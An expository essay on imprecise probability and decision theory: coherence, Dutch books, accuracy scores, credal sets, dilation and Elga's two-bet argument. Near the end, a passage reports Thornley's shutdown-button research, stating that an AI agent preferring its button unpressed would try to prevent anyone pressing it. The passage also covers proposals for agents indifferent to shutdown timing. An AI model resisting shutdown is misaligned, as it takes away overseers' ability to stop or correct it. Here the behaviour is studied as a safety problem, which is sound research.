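Walley required more of these prices than avoiding sure loss. Suppose a pump has failed because of a worn bearing, a blocked inlet or bad wiring, and only one of these can be the cause. A reasoner will pay 0.20 for a ticket on the bearing, 0.30 for one on the inlet, and at most 0.40 for one on "bearing or inlet". Nobody can use these prices to make it lose for certain. But the first two tickets together pay exactly what the third does, so the reasoner is already willing to pay 0.50 for that payout. Walley called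 prices coherent when none is lower than the others imply, so coherence here requires a price of at least 0.50 for the third ticket.

Walley proved that prices are coherent exactly when some set of probability functions, called a credal set, produces all of them. Each buying price is the lowest value in the set, and each selling price is the highest. For example, if the set contains every probability function that gives A a probability between 0.30 and 0.60, the buying price for A is 0.30 and the selling price is 0.60. A system avoids sure loss exactly when at least one probability function fits between its buying and selling prices, but it does not have to choose or use that function.

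The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that one-sided prices reveal too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a reasoner might refuse every bet except at extremely favourable odds, whatever it believed. A system that buys every ticket at 0 and sells every ticket at 1 is coherent but useless as a source of forecasts. The encyclopedia entry weighs this objection against Kaplan's 1983 accusation that orthodox Bayesians are guilty of false precision. Someone who says 0.80 because they have to give a number may have no reason for choosing 0.80. A single price also commits the reasoner to bet on matters it knows nothing about. If one side of a bet has an expected value of −2, the other has an expected value of +2, so a precise reasoner always finds at least one side acceptable.

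Even two-sided prices can be poor evidence of belief. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (2025), consider a bookmaker who already knows whether A is true and chooses which side of the bet to take. If the system's credence in A is 0.70 and it names that price, it will lose, because the bookmaker will take the winning side. It does best to name a price of 1, which loses nothing if A is true, so an observer learns only that its credence is above one half. With one-sided prices, the system can avoid any loss by buying at 0 and selling at 1, and the observer learns nothing about its credence.

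### When prices change over time

The argument for conditionalization needs a different Dutch book, with trades at two times. The pump monitor described earlier resets its credence in a fault to 0.10 every midnight. If the warning light came on in the afternoon, then at 11 p.m. the monitor will pay 0.31 for a ticket on a fault, and after midnight it will sell the same ticket for 0.10, with no new evidence in between.

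The philosopher David Lewis devised a more general strategy, which also works against a monitor that responds to the light by the wrong amount. Suppose its probability for a fault is 0.10, for the light coming on 0.26, and for a fault given the light 0.31. But it plans to move only to 0.20 if the light comes on. Before anyone checks the light, a bookmaker sells the monitor two things at prices that it considers fair:

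- a $1 ticket on a fault for 0.31, with a full refund if the light stays off;
- a ticket that pays 0.11 if the light comes on, for about 0.03.

If the light stays off, the monitor gets its refund on the first ticket and loses the 0.03 it paid for the second. If the light comes on, the bookmaker buys back the first ticket at the monitor's new price of 0.20. The monitor loses 0.11 on that ticket and collects 0.11 on the second, so it is still down the 0.03 it paid for the second. If the monitor had planned to move to a price above 0.31, the bookmaker could make the same trades in reverse, so the only safe plan is to move to exactly 0.31.

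This works only if the bookmaker knows the monitor's updating rule in advance. The monitor must also trade at both times and learn exactly one item from a list of possibilities it could have written beforehand. If the monitor had no settled rule and might move to either 0.20 or 0.45, the bookmaker would not know which side to take. The argument therefore counts against planning to violate conditionalization, but not against changing one's mind in an unforeseen way. That makes it more relevant to a program with a fixed updating rule than to most people. However, a general reasoner often cannot list in advance everything it might learn, as the argument requires.

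The argument also assumes that the reasoner would buy or sell a ticket at the same price. A reasoner with separate buying and selling prices loses money by reselling a ticket only if its later selling price is below its earlier buying price. It can therefore revise both prices a good deal without losing money this way.

### Accuracy instead of money

Some philosophers dislike Dutch book arguments because losing money is a practical failure, and they want to know what is wrong with incoherent beliefs as beliefs. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, trace the main alternative to another argument by de Finetti, in which a reasoner is penalized for the distance between its credences and the truth. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce reinterpreted this penalty as a measure of inaccuracy, which matters even if no penalty is imposed.

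The best-known measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score. It assigns 1 to a true proposition and 0 to a false one, then adds up the squared differences between these values and the reasoner's credences. A reasoner with credences of 0.60 in both A and not-A scores 0.16 for the true proposition and 0.36 for the false one, or 0.52 in total. Credences of 0.50 in each would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The second pair is more accurate whichever proposition is true, so holding the first pair is a needless error.

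A graph with the credence in A on one axis and the credence in not-A on the other shows why this always happens. The truth is at one of two corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the Brier score is the squared distance to that corner. Credences that obey the axioms lie on the straight line between the corners. Moving from any point off the line to the nearest point on it reduces the distance to both corners. For example, (0.80, 0.40) has a Brier score of 0.20 if A is true and 1.00 if it is false, while the nearest point on the line, (0.70, 0.30), has scores of 0.18 and 0.98.

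De Finetti proved that the betting and accuracy tests agree. A set of numbers used as betting prices avoids a Dutch book if and only if no rival set is certain to beat it under the Brier score. Many other scores also work. They are usually required to be strictly proper, which means that a reasoner with a given probability function always expects its own credences to score better than any others. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, describes a 2009 theorem by Predd and colleagues that covers any strictly proper score that is continuous and adds up penalties proposition by proposition, provided there are finitely many possible states of the world. Under these conditions, for any forecast that violates the probability axioms, some probabilistic forecast scores strictly better in every state. Pruss replaced continuity with a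 weaker condition and proved that nothing weaker would be enough.

The theorem can fail if the score is not continuous. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that under some discontinuous scores, an incoherent forecast is certain to score worse than some other forecasts, but all of those are incoherent too. A reasoner could then keep improving its score without ever reaching a probability function.

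The requirement that the score be strictly proper matters even more. If the penalty is the distance from the truth rather than its square, (0.60, 0.60) and (0.50, 0.50) both receive a penalty of exactly 1, and the argument against the first pair fails. This score is not strictly proper, because a reasoner with a credence of 0.60 in A would expect to do best by reporting 1. That is a good reason to avoid it when rewarding honest forecasters. It is less clear why a measure of accuracy must make every probability function look best to whoever holds it, without doing the same for any other credences. A sceptic about probabilism might say that this requirement favours probabilities from the start.

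The dominance argument can also conflict with the evidence. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler cite an argument for this by Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. Suppose the evidence requires a credence of 0.60 in A, and a reasoner has a credence of 0.60 in both A and not-A. No pair of credences that is more accurate whether or not A is true gives A a credence of 0.60, and the pairs that also obey the axioms all put A within about 0.01 of 0.50. The evidence supports (0.60, 0.40), but if A is false, that pair has an inaccuracy score of 0.72, which is worse than the 0.52 for (0.60, 0.60). The reasoner's credences are flawed, as the theorem implies, but the reasoner should not necessarily adopt the more accurate replacements it guarantees.

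### Scoring an interval

The accuracy argument has assumed precision from the start, because every credence so far has been a single number. Comparing precise and imprecise beliefs requires a way to score the accuracy of an interval.

Suppose a reasoner assigns A a probability interval from 0.30 to 0.60. One simple proposal is to penalize the interval by the average of the Brier penalties at its two ends, counting only the forecast for A. The penalty is then 0.325 if A is true and 0.225 if A is false. A precise forecast of 0.45 has a lower penalty in both cases, 0.3025 if A is true and 0.2025 if A is false.

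If we subtract 0.0225 from the interval's inaccuracy penalties, they become identical to those of 0.45, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. If we subtract 0.03, the interval does better than 0.45 whatever the truth. But then nobody who cared about accuracy could have a credence of 0.45, even about a coin known to land heads 45% of the time.

A more sophisticated score would not avoid this problem. Each precise forecast can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its penalty if A is true on one axis and its penalty if A is false on the other. For a continuous, strictly proper score, these points form an unbroken curve along which one penalty rises as the other falls. The interval's two penalties also define a point. If that point is on the worse side of the curve, some precise forecast does better than the interval whether or not A is true. If it is on the curve, some precise forecast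 receives exactly the same penalties. If it is on the better side, the interval does better than some precise forecast whether or not A is true.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, real-valued score can be strictly proper for forecasts consisting of lower and upper probabilities. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, uses a simpler version of this result to argue that anyone who bases rationality on accuracy must deny that imprecise credences are ever required. She argues that even allowing them creates problems. Her conclusion depends on basing rationality on accuracy, so if people with poor evidence really should have imprecise credences, then rationality involves something besides accuracy.

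Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler set out the premises that lead to the impossibility result. Inaccuracy must be a single real number that depends only on the belief and the truth, and it must change gradually as the belief changes. If one belief state is at least as accurate as another whatever the truth, the first cannot be irrational on grounds of accuracy while the second is rational. A rational reasoner must also regard its own belief state as the only one that is rational on grounds of accuracy, a condition they call strict immodesty. Together, these premises contradict the claim that imprecise beliefs can be rational.

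People disagree about which premise to give up. Joyce, who supports both accuracy arguments and imprecise credences, would drop the requirement that inaccuracy always be a single number. According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb take the result as a further reason to reject imprecise credences. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler themselves reject strict immodesty. If Jules's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.900 and Jim's is 0.901, strict immodesty requires each to consider the other's credence irrational. It seems enough that neither considers his own irrational.

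This weaker requirement allows imprecise beliefs, but accuracy then gives little guidance about when to have them. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, point out that the standard accuracy-based approaches let a reasoner switch between precise and imprecise credences arbitrarily, without new evidence. They propose evaluating credences through educated guesses instead. On this account, imprecise credences are permissible and it can be rational to move arbitrarily from them to precise ones, but the reverse move is always irrational.

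Other replies make the score depend on a reasoner's attitude to uncertainty. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) describes a family of scores by the philosopher Jason Konek, based on a criterion that balances the best case against the worst case. Carr's *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* (2015) finds that imprecision comes out best only under certain combinations of accuracy measure and decision rule. Someone who doesn't already share the attitude behind such a combination has no reason to accept the result.

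Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues instead keep an ordinary score for precise forecasts and ask which forecasts a reasoner with a credal set would be willing to give. As an example of a suitable choice rule, they give E-admissibility, which allows any option that is best under at least one probability function in the set. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4, and the reasoner's credal set contains just those two values. Under any strictly proper score, the reasoner will accept 1/4 and 3/4 as forecasts and reject all others, so an observer who sees all the acceptable forecasts can recover the set exactly.

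A more cautious rule, which picks the forecast with the best worst-case expected score, does not reveal the reasoner's credal set. Under this rule, the reasoner reports 1/2 with the Brier score and about 0.58 with another strictly proper score. The method also only reveals what someone believes. It does not show that a credal set makes a reasoner more accurate than a single probability function does.

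*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* argues that a forecaster with imprecise beliefs cannot decide what to report without knowing how the person using the forecast would choose under uncertainty. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026), which studies how much caution users want from a classifier, notes that the closest work on scoring credal sets is still mainly theoretical and lacks a fully usable procedure. An engineer training a network to give precise probabilities can choose from many strictly proper scores, but there is no equally neutral choice for intervals. This is a practical reason to prefer precise outputs, but it does not show that they are best for every purpose.

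### From choices to probabilities

The statistician Leonard Savage began with preferences in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), without assuming that a reasoner sets prices or has numerical beliefs. He treated an act as an assignment of an outcome to every possible state of the world. "Run the pump", for instance, leads to a breakdown if the pump is faulty and to normal production if it is sound. In words, his axioms are:

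1. The reasoner can rank any two acts, counting ties, and its rankings are transitive.
2. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome does not affect which act the reasoner prefers. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
3. The ranking of outcomes is the same in every state.
4. Which of two propositions the reasoner would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
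5. The reasoner prefers at least one outcome to another.
6. If the reasoner prefers one act to another, it can divide the states into finitely many groups so small that changing the outcome of either act in any one group would not reverse the preference.
7. If the reasoner prefers an act to every outcome that a second act could have, it does not prefer the second act, and likewise in reverse. This matters only when an act has infinitely many possible outcomes.

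Savage proved that a reasoner whose preferences satisfy these axioms ranks acts by expected utility. Those preferences determine a single probability function and, apart from the choice of zero and unit, a single utility scale.

The probabilities come from comparing bets. Suppose a reasoner considers all 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses equally good to bet on. It would rather bet that a pump is faulty than bet on any 315 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 316 of them than on a fault. Its probability for a fault is therefore between 315/1,024 and 316/1,024, or about 0.308. More tosses narrow the range. The sixth axiom ensures that the world can be divided as finely as necessary, much as the added coins do in some repairs of Cox's theorem.

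The single function comes mainly from the first axiom. A reasoner that cannot rank some acts may have preferences that fit many probability functions, which together form a credal set. The sure-thing principle rules out the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, because adding a win on yellow to both bets should not reverse a preference for red over black. A defender of Savage will consider those choices a mistake, while someone who thinks unknown odds are a legitimate reason for caution will reject the principle. The theorem can't settle this dispute because it assumes the principle.

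A system that satisfies every one of Savage's axioms chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility with a single probability function, but its beliefs need not match that function. Imagine a reasoner whose strength of belief in each proposition is the square of Savage's probability. It believes to degree 0.25 that a fair coin will land heads, and to the same degree that it will land tails. If it takes the square root of each strength of belief before weighing outcomes, it makes the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian, although its beliefs break the addition rule. Savage's probability function is unique only if one describes the reasoner as maximizing expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers still disagree about what such representation theorems prove.

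A real system's choices rarely determine a single probability function. To find one exact probability, an observer would need to know the system's preferences among endless imaginary acts, including some it will never be able to perform. The pump switch only runs or stops a pump, so many probability functions describe it equally well.

### Rules that no rival beats everywhere

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald compared complete decision rules, which specify what a system should do for each observation it might make. Each rule has an average loss in each possible state of the world. A rule is dominated if another rule's average loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one.

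The pump monitor makes a convenient example, with the same light (on for 80% of faulty pumps and 20% of sound ones) and the same costs of 10 for stopping a pump and 50 for running a faulty one. There are four rules that do not involve chance:

| Rule | Average cost if the pump is faulty | Average cost if the pump is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | 50 | 0 |
| Always stop | 10 | 10 |
| Stop when the light is on | 18 | 2 |
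| Stop when the light is off | 42 | 8 |

Stopping when the light is off is worse in both states than stopping when it is on, so an engineer can reject it without knowing how common faults are. The same is true of tossing a coin to decide between always running and always stopping, which costs an average of 30 in one state and 5 in the other. None of the other three rules in the table is dominated.

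Wald's complete class theorem applies when there are finitely many states, the costs are finite, rules may use chance, and the set of achievable costs includes its own boundary. Every undominated rule is then a Bayes rule, meaning that it minimizes expected cost for some prior. With two states, a graph of the costs shows why. The undominated rules lie along the lower-left edge of the achievable region. This edge bends outwards, so at each point on it, a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the odds of a fault under a prior that makes the rule at that point optimal.

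Under broader conditions that allow infinitely many states, undominated rules are either Bayes rules or limits of them. Suppose a thermometer has normally distributed errors and we judge estimates of the temperature by their squared error. Reporting the reading is undominated, but no prior gives this rule, because every prior shifts the estimate at least slightly away from the reading. As the prior spreads over a wider range of temperatures, the shift shrinks towards zero.

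The theorem does not select a prior. For the pump, always running is optimal if the prior probability of a fault is below about 0.06, stopping only when the light is on is optimal from there up to 0.50, and always stopping is optimal above 0.50. All three rules pass Wald's test, but in a factory where one pump in ten is faulty, stopping only when the light is on costs 3.6 per pump on average, always running costs 5, and always stopping costs 10. An engineer needs to know the fault rate to compare the rules this way, and the theorem does not supply it.

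An undominated rule also doesn't have to come from Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a designer has no opinion about the fault rate and wants the lowest worst-case cost. That designer will stop every pump, which limits the cost to 10. This choice is also optimal for a Bayesian with a prior of 0.50 or more, but the designer never used such a prior.

Wald's theorem constrains a system more when it makes several decisions about the same facts. Suppose one module decides whether to stop the pump and another decides whether to order a replacement, with the same costs and the same warning light. The first module never stops the pump and the second always orders a replacement. Each rule is undominated on its own, but together they cost 60 if the pump is faulty and 10 if it is sound. If both modules followed the light, they would cost 36 and 4. The first pair behaves as though faults were very rare in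 one decision and very common in the other. If the theorem's conditions hold for the combined problem, an undominated pair must be optimal for some shared prior.

This is probably the best argument of the four for treating a whole system as if it had one probability function. It is limited, though, because Wald's framework takes the 80% and 20% figures as given and judges each rule by its average loss in each state. If the light's reliability is unknown, an engineer has to treat each possible reliability as part of a separate state, which can make the list of states very long. The system also does not have to store the shared prior anywhere, because the engineer can compare the losses on paper and wire both modules to the same light.

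## Can a system reason and act well with a set of probability functions?

The betting argument doesn't rule out credal sets, because they allow one price for buying a bet and another for selling it. But a system also has to learn from evidence and choose between actions, and both are harder with a set than with a single function. Some critics think these difficulties are serious enough to reject credal sets.

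### Learning with a set

As with the urn earlier, the reasoner conditionalizes each function in the set separately and drops any that gave the evidence a probability of zero. Suppose an engineer knows only that between 5% and 20% of pumps are faulty. A warning light is four times as likely to come on for a faulty pump as for a working one. When it comes on, the lower probability of a fault rises from 0.05 to 0.17 and the upper one from 0.20 to 0.50. The interval widens even though the light is good evidence. If four more independent lights of the same quality come on, the interval shrinks to between 0.98 and 0.996.

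The functions never converge this way if the set starts with every probability from 0 to 1. After the five lights, a function that began at 1/1,025 has reached one half, and those that began lower are still below one half. For every probability between 0 and 1, some function ends up there, so the interval still runs from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia. A system that started in Norton's three-valued state of ignorance failed to learn in much the same way.

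Walley was not troubled by this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a prior with no information naturally leads to an equally uninformative conclusion, and that priors close to total ignorance can still give reasonable results. But those results depend heavily on how close the priors are. If the engineer leaves out prior probabilities below 0.01, the five lights raise the lower probability of a fault to 0.91. If she leaves out only those below 0.0001, they raise it to 0.09. Someone has to choose the cut-off, and ignorance about pumps gives no basis for choosing it.

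### Choosing with a set

Under a set of probability functions, each act has a range of expected values rather than a single one. The table gives the ranges for four bets on Ellsberg's urn, each of which pays $1 if it wins. The unknown number of black balls is k.

| Bet | Expected value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | k/90 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | (90 − k)/90 | 1/3 | 1 |
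| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The most cautious of the usual rules, often called maximin, is to choose the act with the highest minimum expected utility. It gives Ellsberg's pattern of choices, red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". But it can also be absurdly cautious: someone following it would take one certain cent over a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is black, because there might be no black balls.

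The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any act that is best under at least one function in the set. Red is best if there are at most 30 black balls, and black is best if there are at least 30, so the reasoner may bet on either. It may also choose either bet in the other pair, for the same reason. The rule therefore permits both Ellsberg's pattern and its reverse.

Maximality, a rule from Walley's book, rejects an act only if some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every function. It agrees with E-admissibility about the bets in the table, but the two rules can differ when there are three options. Suppose the reasoner can choose a bet that pays $1 on black, $1 on yellow, or 90 cents on red. The red bet is worth 30 cents. At least one of the other bets is worth a third of a dollar or more, whatever the number of black balls, so the red bet is never best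 and E-admissibility forbids it. Maximality allows it, because black is worse than red if there are few black balls and yellow is worse than red if there are many. Maximin requires it, because either of the other bets might be worth nothing.

If a reasoner tosses a fair coin to choose between betting on black and betting on yellow, its expected gain is 1/3 whatever the urn contains, and all three rules then reject the red bet. Without the coin, machines with the same credal set could behave differently because they use different rules.

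### When learning spreads belief

Let C be the proposition that a fair coin landed heads, and let D be a proposition whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The coin has nothing to do with D, so C has probability 1/2 and is independent of D under every function in the set. The reasoner then learns that C and D are either both true or both false.

If a function gives D the probability d, then C and D are both true with probability d/2 and both false with probability (1 − d)/2, so they agree with probability 1/2. After learning that they agree, the probability of C is d/2 divided by 1/2, which is d. Since d could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of C spreads from exactly 1/2 to that whole interval, an effect called dilation. Learning that C and D disagree would have the same effect, with 1 − d in place of d.

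The philosopher Roger White illustrates this with a painted coin. Someone who knows whether D is true paints over the coin's markings, then writes whichever of "D" and "not D" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. The coin is tossed and lands with "D" showing. White finds it strange that a reasoner who knows nothing about D should change its opinion about heads. It is stranger still that the reasoner starts at exactly 1/2 for heads even though it can foresee that its opinion will change whichever side lands up.

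One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops, is to imagine a committee of precise Bayesians with different opinions about D. On seeing "D", a member who was 90% sure of D should become 90% sure of heads, and one who was 20% sure should drop to 20%. Only a member who was exactly 50% sure of D should keep the same opinion about heads. The members agreed about heads before and now disagree, but none of them has made a mistake. The reasoner's state after seeing "D" also differs from its state after seeing "not D", even though the interval for heads is the same in both. If "D" is showing, heads and D are either both true or both false, while if "not D" is showing, exactly one of them is true.

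This explains why dilation happens, but it doesn't remove the practical problem. If a bet wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails, the reasoner values it at 50 cents under every function before looking at the coin. After looking, the bet's lowest expected value is a loss of $1, so a maximin reasoner refuses it whichever side it sees. That reasoner would pay up to 50 cents not to look. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that a precise Bayesian would never pay to avoid free information.

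Dilation also makes it hard to treat the width of an interval as a measure of ignorance. The reasoner knows more after seeing the coin than before, yet its interval for heads has widened from a single value to the full range from 0 to 1.

### Two bets and a sure $5

The best-known argument against credal sets concerns a reasoner whose probability for some proposition H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes two bets that someone offers it, one straight after the other:

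- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false.

Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5. The reasoner knows that both bets will be offered, cares only about money, and will learn nothing about H between the two offers. If its probability for H were a single number h, Bet A would have an expected value of 15 − 25h and Bet B would have an expected value of 25h − 10. A precise reasoner accepts Bet A if h is below 0.6 and Bet B if h is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one.

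For the imprecise reasoner, the expected value of Bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. E-admissibility and maximality both permit the reasoner to accept or refuse each bet when considering it alone. It may therefore refuse both and gain nothing, although accepting both would earn $5 whether or not H is true. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would do this, and concludes that perfect rationality requires exact probabilities.

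He considers several ways to avoid this problem. One is for the reasoner to bet according to the midpoint of its interval, 0.45. But then it would value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, and anyone who objects to exact credences should object to exact prices too. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, also credits Sarah Moss with pointing out that someone who follows the midpoint rule may not even bet like a precise Bayesian. Suppose a pump failure has three possible causes, and the reasoner's probability for each is the interval from 0 to 1. The reasoner would value a ticket that pays $1 at 50 cents for each cause, so it would pay $1.50 for three tickets of which exactly one will win.

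Alternatively, the reasoner's beliefs could narrow whenever it acts. Refusing Bet A would narrow the probability of H to between 0.6 and 0.8, which would make Bet B attractive. But by the same reasoning, someone who put on a rain poncho instead of a suede jacket would have to become confident of rain because of what they were wearing.

A more natural suggestion is that the reasoner should take its earlier choices into account. It could plan to accept Bet B if it refuses Bet A, or treat refusing both as irrational even though each refusal is acceptable. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one case she has already refused Bet A, and in another nobody offered it to her. She would win or lose the same amounts on Bet B in both cases, so he thinks rationality can't require her to accept it in one and leave it optional in the other. He argues that unless she minds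 breaking a plan, a rule against doing so makes no more sense than a rule against breaking mirrors.

Elga had also claimed that maximin allows a reasoner to refuse both bets, but he withdrew this claim in the 2012 errata because a maximin reasoner can look ahead. If it has accepted Bet A, it will accept Bet B, because accepting guarantees $5 while refusing leaves it with a lowest expected value of −$5. If it has refused Bet A, it will refuse Bet B too and get nothing. At the start it is therefore choosing between $5 and nothing, so it accepts Bet A.

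This solution even satisfies Elga's requirement about Sally. After refusing Bet A, the maximin reasoner treats Bet B as it would if Bet A had never been offered. It accepts Bet B only when it already holds Bet A, and accepting then has different consequences. As Elga notes, though, a maximin reasoner will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, as in the case of the painted coin.

Other defenders question whether refusing both bets is so bad. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that an imprecise reasoner can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, offers a rule that gives the answer Elga wanted, but also constructs a more elaborate series of choices that is harder for imprecise reasoners to handle. Elga's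 argument is therefore less conclusive than it first looks, but it shows that a system with a credal set needs to consider its choices together.

### Can others exploit an agent that won't compare?

A reasoner that finds neither of two options better may be indifferent between them, or it may be unable to compare them, in which case its preferences are incomplete. One test is to improve one option slightly, such as by adding a dollar. Someone who was indifferent will now prefer the improved option, but someone who couldn't compare the two may still have no preference. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, describes a person who has thought at length about whether pausing AI development would raise or lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. The person can't say that either is more likely, but also doesn't find them equally plausible.

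Such gaps in preference seem to make an agent exploitable. An agent that follows maximality has no preference between 31 cents and a ticket that pays $1 on black, and none between the ticket and 30 cents. It may trade 31 cents for the ticket and then the ticket for 30 cents, losing a cent. Some AI theorists have concluded that a capable agent must have complete preferences.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies this. An agent can have a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. If it had given up 31 cents, it would keep the ticket and refuse the 30 cents. The policy conflicts with Elga's view of Sally, since it makes the agent's choices depend on offers that no longer affect what it can win. But someone designing a machine may not care whether the policy is rational at every step. The machine only has to remember past offers to follow the policy,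 and then nobody can take its money this way.

Thornley's interest in the question comes from work on AI agents that might resist being switched off. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, summarise his results. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers the button pressed will try to cause that. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other. Thornley therefore proposes an agent with no preference between earlier and later shutdown. This proposal would fail if capable agents had to fill such gaps in their preferences to avoid exploitation.

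Critics such as John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. To illustrate with Elga's bets, suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent is offered Bet A or Bet B, but not both. If it refuses whichever bet it is offered, it gains nothing. If it commits beforehand to accepting, its expected gain is half of 15 − 25h plus half of 25h − 10, which is $2.50 for every value of h. Committing is therefore better than refusing under every function in the agent's set, and Thornley's policy makes no difference because the agent has turned nothing down. Once committed, the agent will treat these offers as a precise reasoner would with a probability for H between 0.4 and 0.6.

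The example shows that gaps can hurt an agent by stopping it from taking a good gamble over which bet it will face. It doesn't show that anyone can drain such an agent's money, so Thornley's original point stands. The agent can also make the commitment without giving up its credal set. If someone later offers it Bet A alone, with no coin toss, it may still refuse. Such commitments might eventually remove the gaps Thornley wants to preserve, depending on which gambles an agent can foresee and whether it can bind itself.

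Benavoli and colleagues see a different use for incompleteness. Companies often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say they can't compare the two. A person who has to choose anyway may choose differently the next time, so a system that learns from these choices will treat indecision as inconsistency.

### A prior over the unknown proportion

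A precise Bayesian may think a set of probability functions is unnecessary, because a prior over the number of black balls can represent ignorance about the urn. If every number from 0 to 60 is equally probable, red and black each have a probability of 1/3 on the first draw. Suppose somebody draws a ball, shows it and puts it back. If it was red, the probability of drawing red next time is still 1/3, because the number of red balls was already known, but if it was black, the probability of drawing black next time rises to 0.45. The reasoner's ignorance shows in how easily new evidence changes the probability. Cheeseman made the same point with his loaded die.

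Carr's *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (2019) defends a version of this for cases without an urn. Carr argues that when evidence is unclear, a reasoner should be uncertain about which credence it supports, but can still have a precise one. She also argues that the complaint about false precision applies to imprecise credences. In an example of Elga's, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Setting the probability that the next item is toothpaste at exactly 0.54 would be arbitrary, but so would choosing an interval from 0.2 to 0.8, since nothing in the evidence favours it over one from 0.2 to 0.80001.

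Defenders of credal sets answer that ignorance about the proportion doesn't determine a single prior. If a fair coin toss decided whether each of the 60 uncertain balls was black or yellow, the resulting prior would also treat the two colours alike and give black a probability of 1/3 on the first draw. But it would make a roughly equal split very likely, so seeing one black ball would raise the probability of another only from 0.333 to 0.339. A reasoner who knows nothing about how the urn was filled has no basis for choosing between this prior and the one that gives 0.45, but can include both in a credal set.

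Changing the units can cause the same trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of how long ice stays in a cloud and how fast it falls, which are inversely related. Suppose the time is between one and four hours. Spreading probability evenly over the time gives a 1/3 chance that it is under two hours, while spreading it evenly over its inverse gives a 2/3 chance.

This seems a good answer to the claim that a prior simply expresses ignorance, but it doesn't answer Carr. The limits of a credal set can matter as much as the shape of a prior, as the engineer found when she had to choose between 0.01 and 0.0001.

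The statistician Ryan Martin argues from the false confidence theorem that a single probability function is the wrong way to represent a lack of prior information. Balch and colleagues proved the theorem in 2019, and Martin (2025) reviews it in *Possibilistic inferential models*. It covers any method that turns data into a smooth probability distribution over an unknown quantity. Whatever probability below 100% someone needs before feeling confident, and whatever frequency below 100% they choose, there are false hypotheses to which the method will give at least that probability at least that often.

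Suppose a gauge has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the true pressure is 5. Whatever the gauge reads, a Bayesian with a flat prior gives a probability above 99% to the false hypothesis that the pressure is not within 0.01 of 5. Martin would use possibility theory instead. If the gauge reads 5.5, his approach gives the hypothesis a necessity of only about 0.38. A Bayesian may object, correctly, that if pressures really vary widely, few will fall in such a narrow band, and 99% is then right. But this objection relies on information about how pressures vary. The theorem counts against using a flat prior in place of information that nobody has.

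Precise priors face a different problem with very long streams of data. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, considers a reasoner that watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and tries to judge whether it is periodic. The reasoner succeeds if its credence that the sequence is periodic eventually settles on the right side of one half. Gordon Belot called a reasoner open-minded if further data could always push its credence to either side of one half. He proved that an open-minded precise Bayesian must be certain from the start that it will succeed, even though it fails on almost every sequence in a standard mathematical sense.

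Weatherson argues that a set of priors can avoid this overconfidence. He compares it to a parliament, which can reasonably hold powers that no single member should have. He admits that the comparison has a drawback, because another philosopher has argued that the best defences of dilation work only if one treats the functions in the set as separate opinions.

### Keeping to the original plan

Combining maximin with function-by-function updating can make a reasoner abandon its plan even when nothing unexpected happens. Suppose a reasoner facing Ellsberg's urn wins $1 immediately if the ball is yellow. Otherwise, it learns that the ball is not yellow and must bet on red or black, again for $1. Before the draw, planning to bet on black guarantees an expected value of 2/3, while planning to bet on red guarantees only 1/3, so it plans to bet on black. If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow,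 the probability of red runs from 1/3 to 1 and that of black from 0 to 2/3, so under maximin it switches to red.

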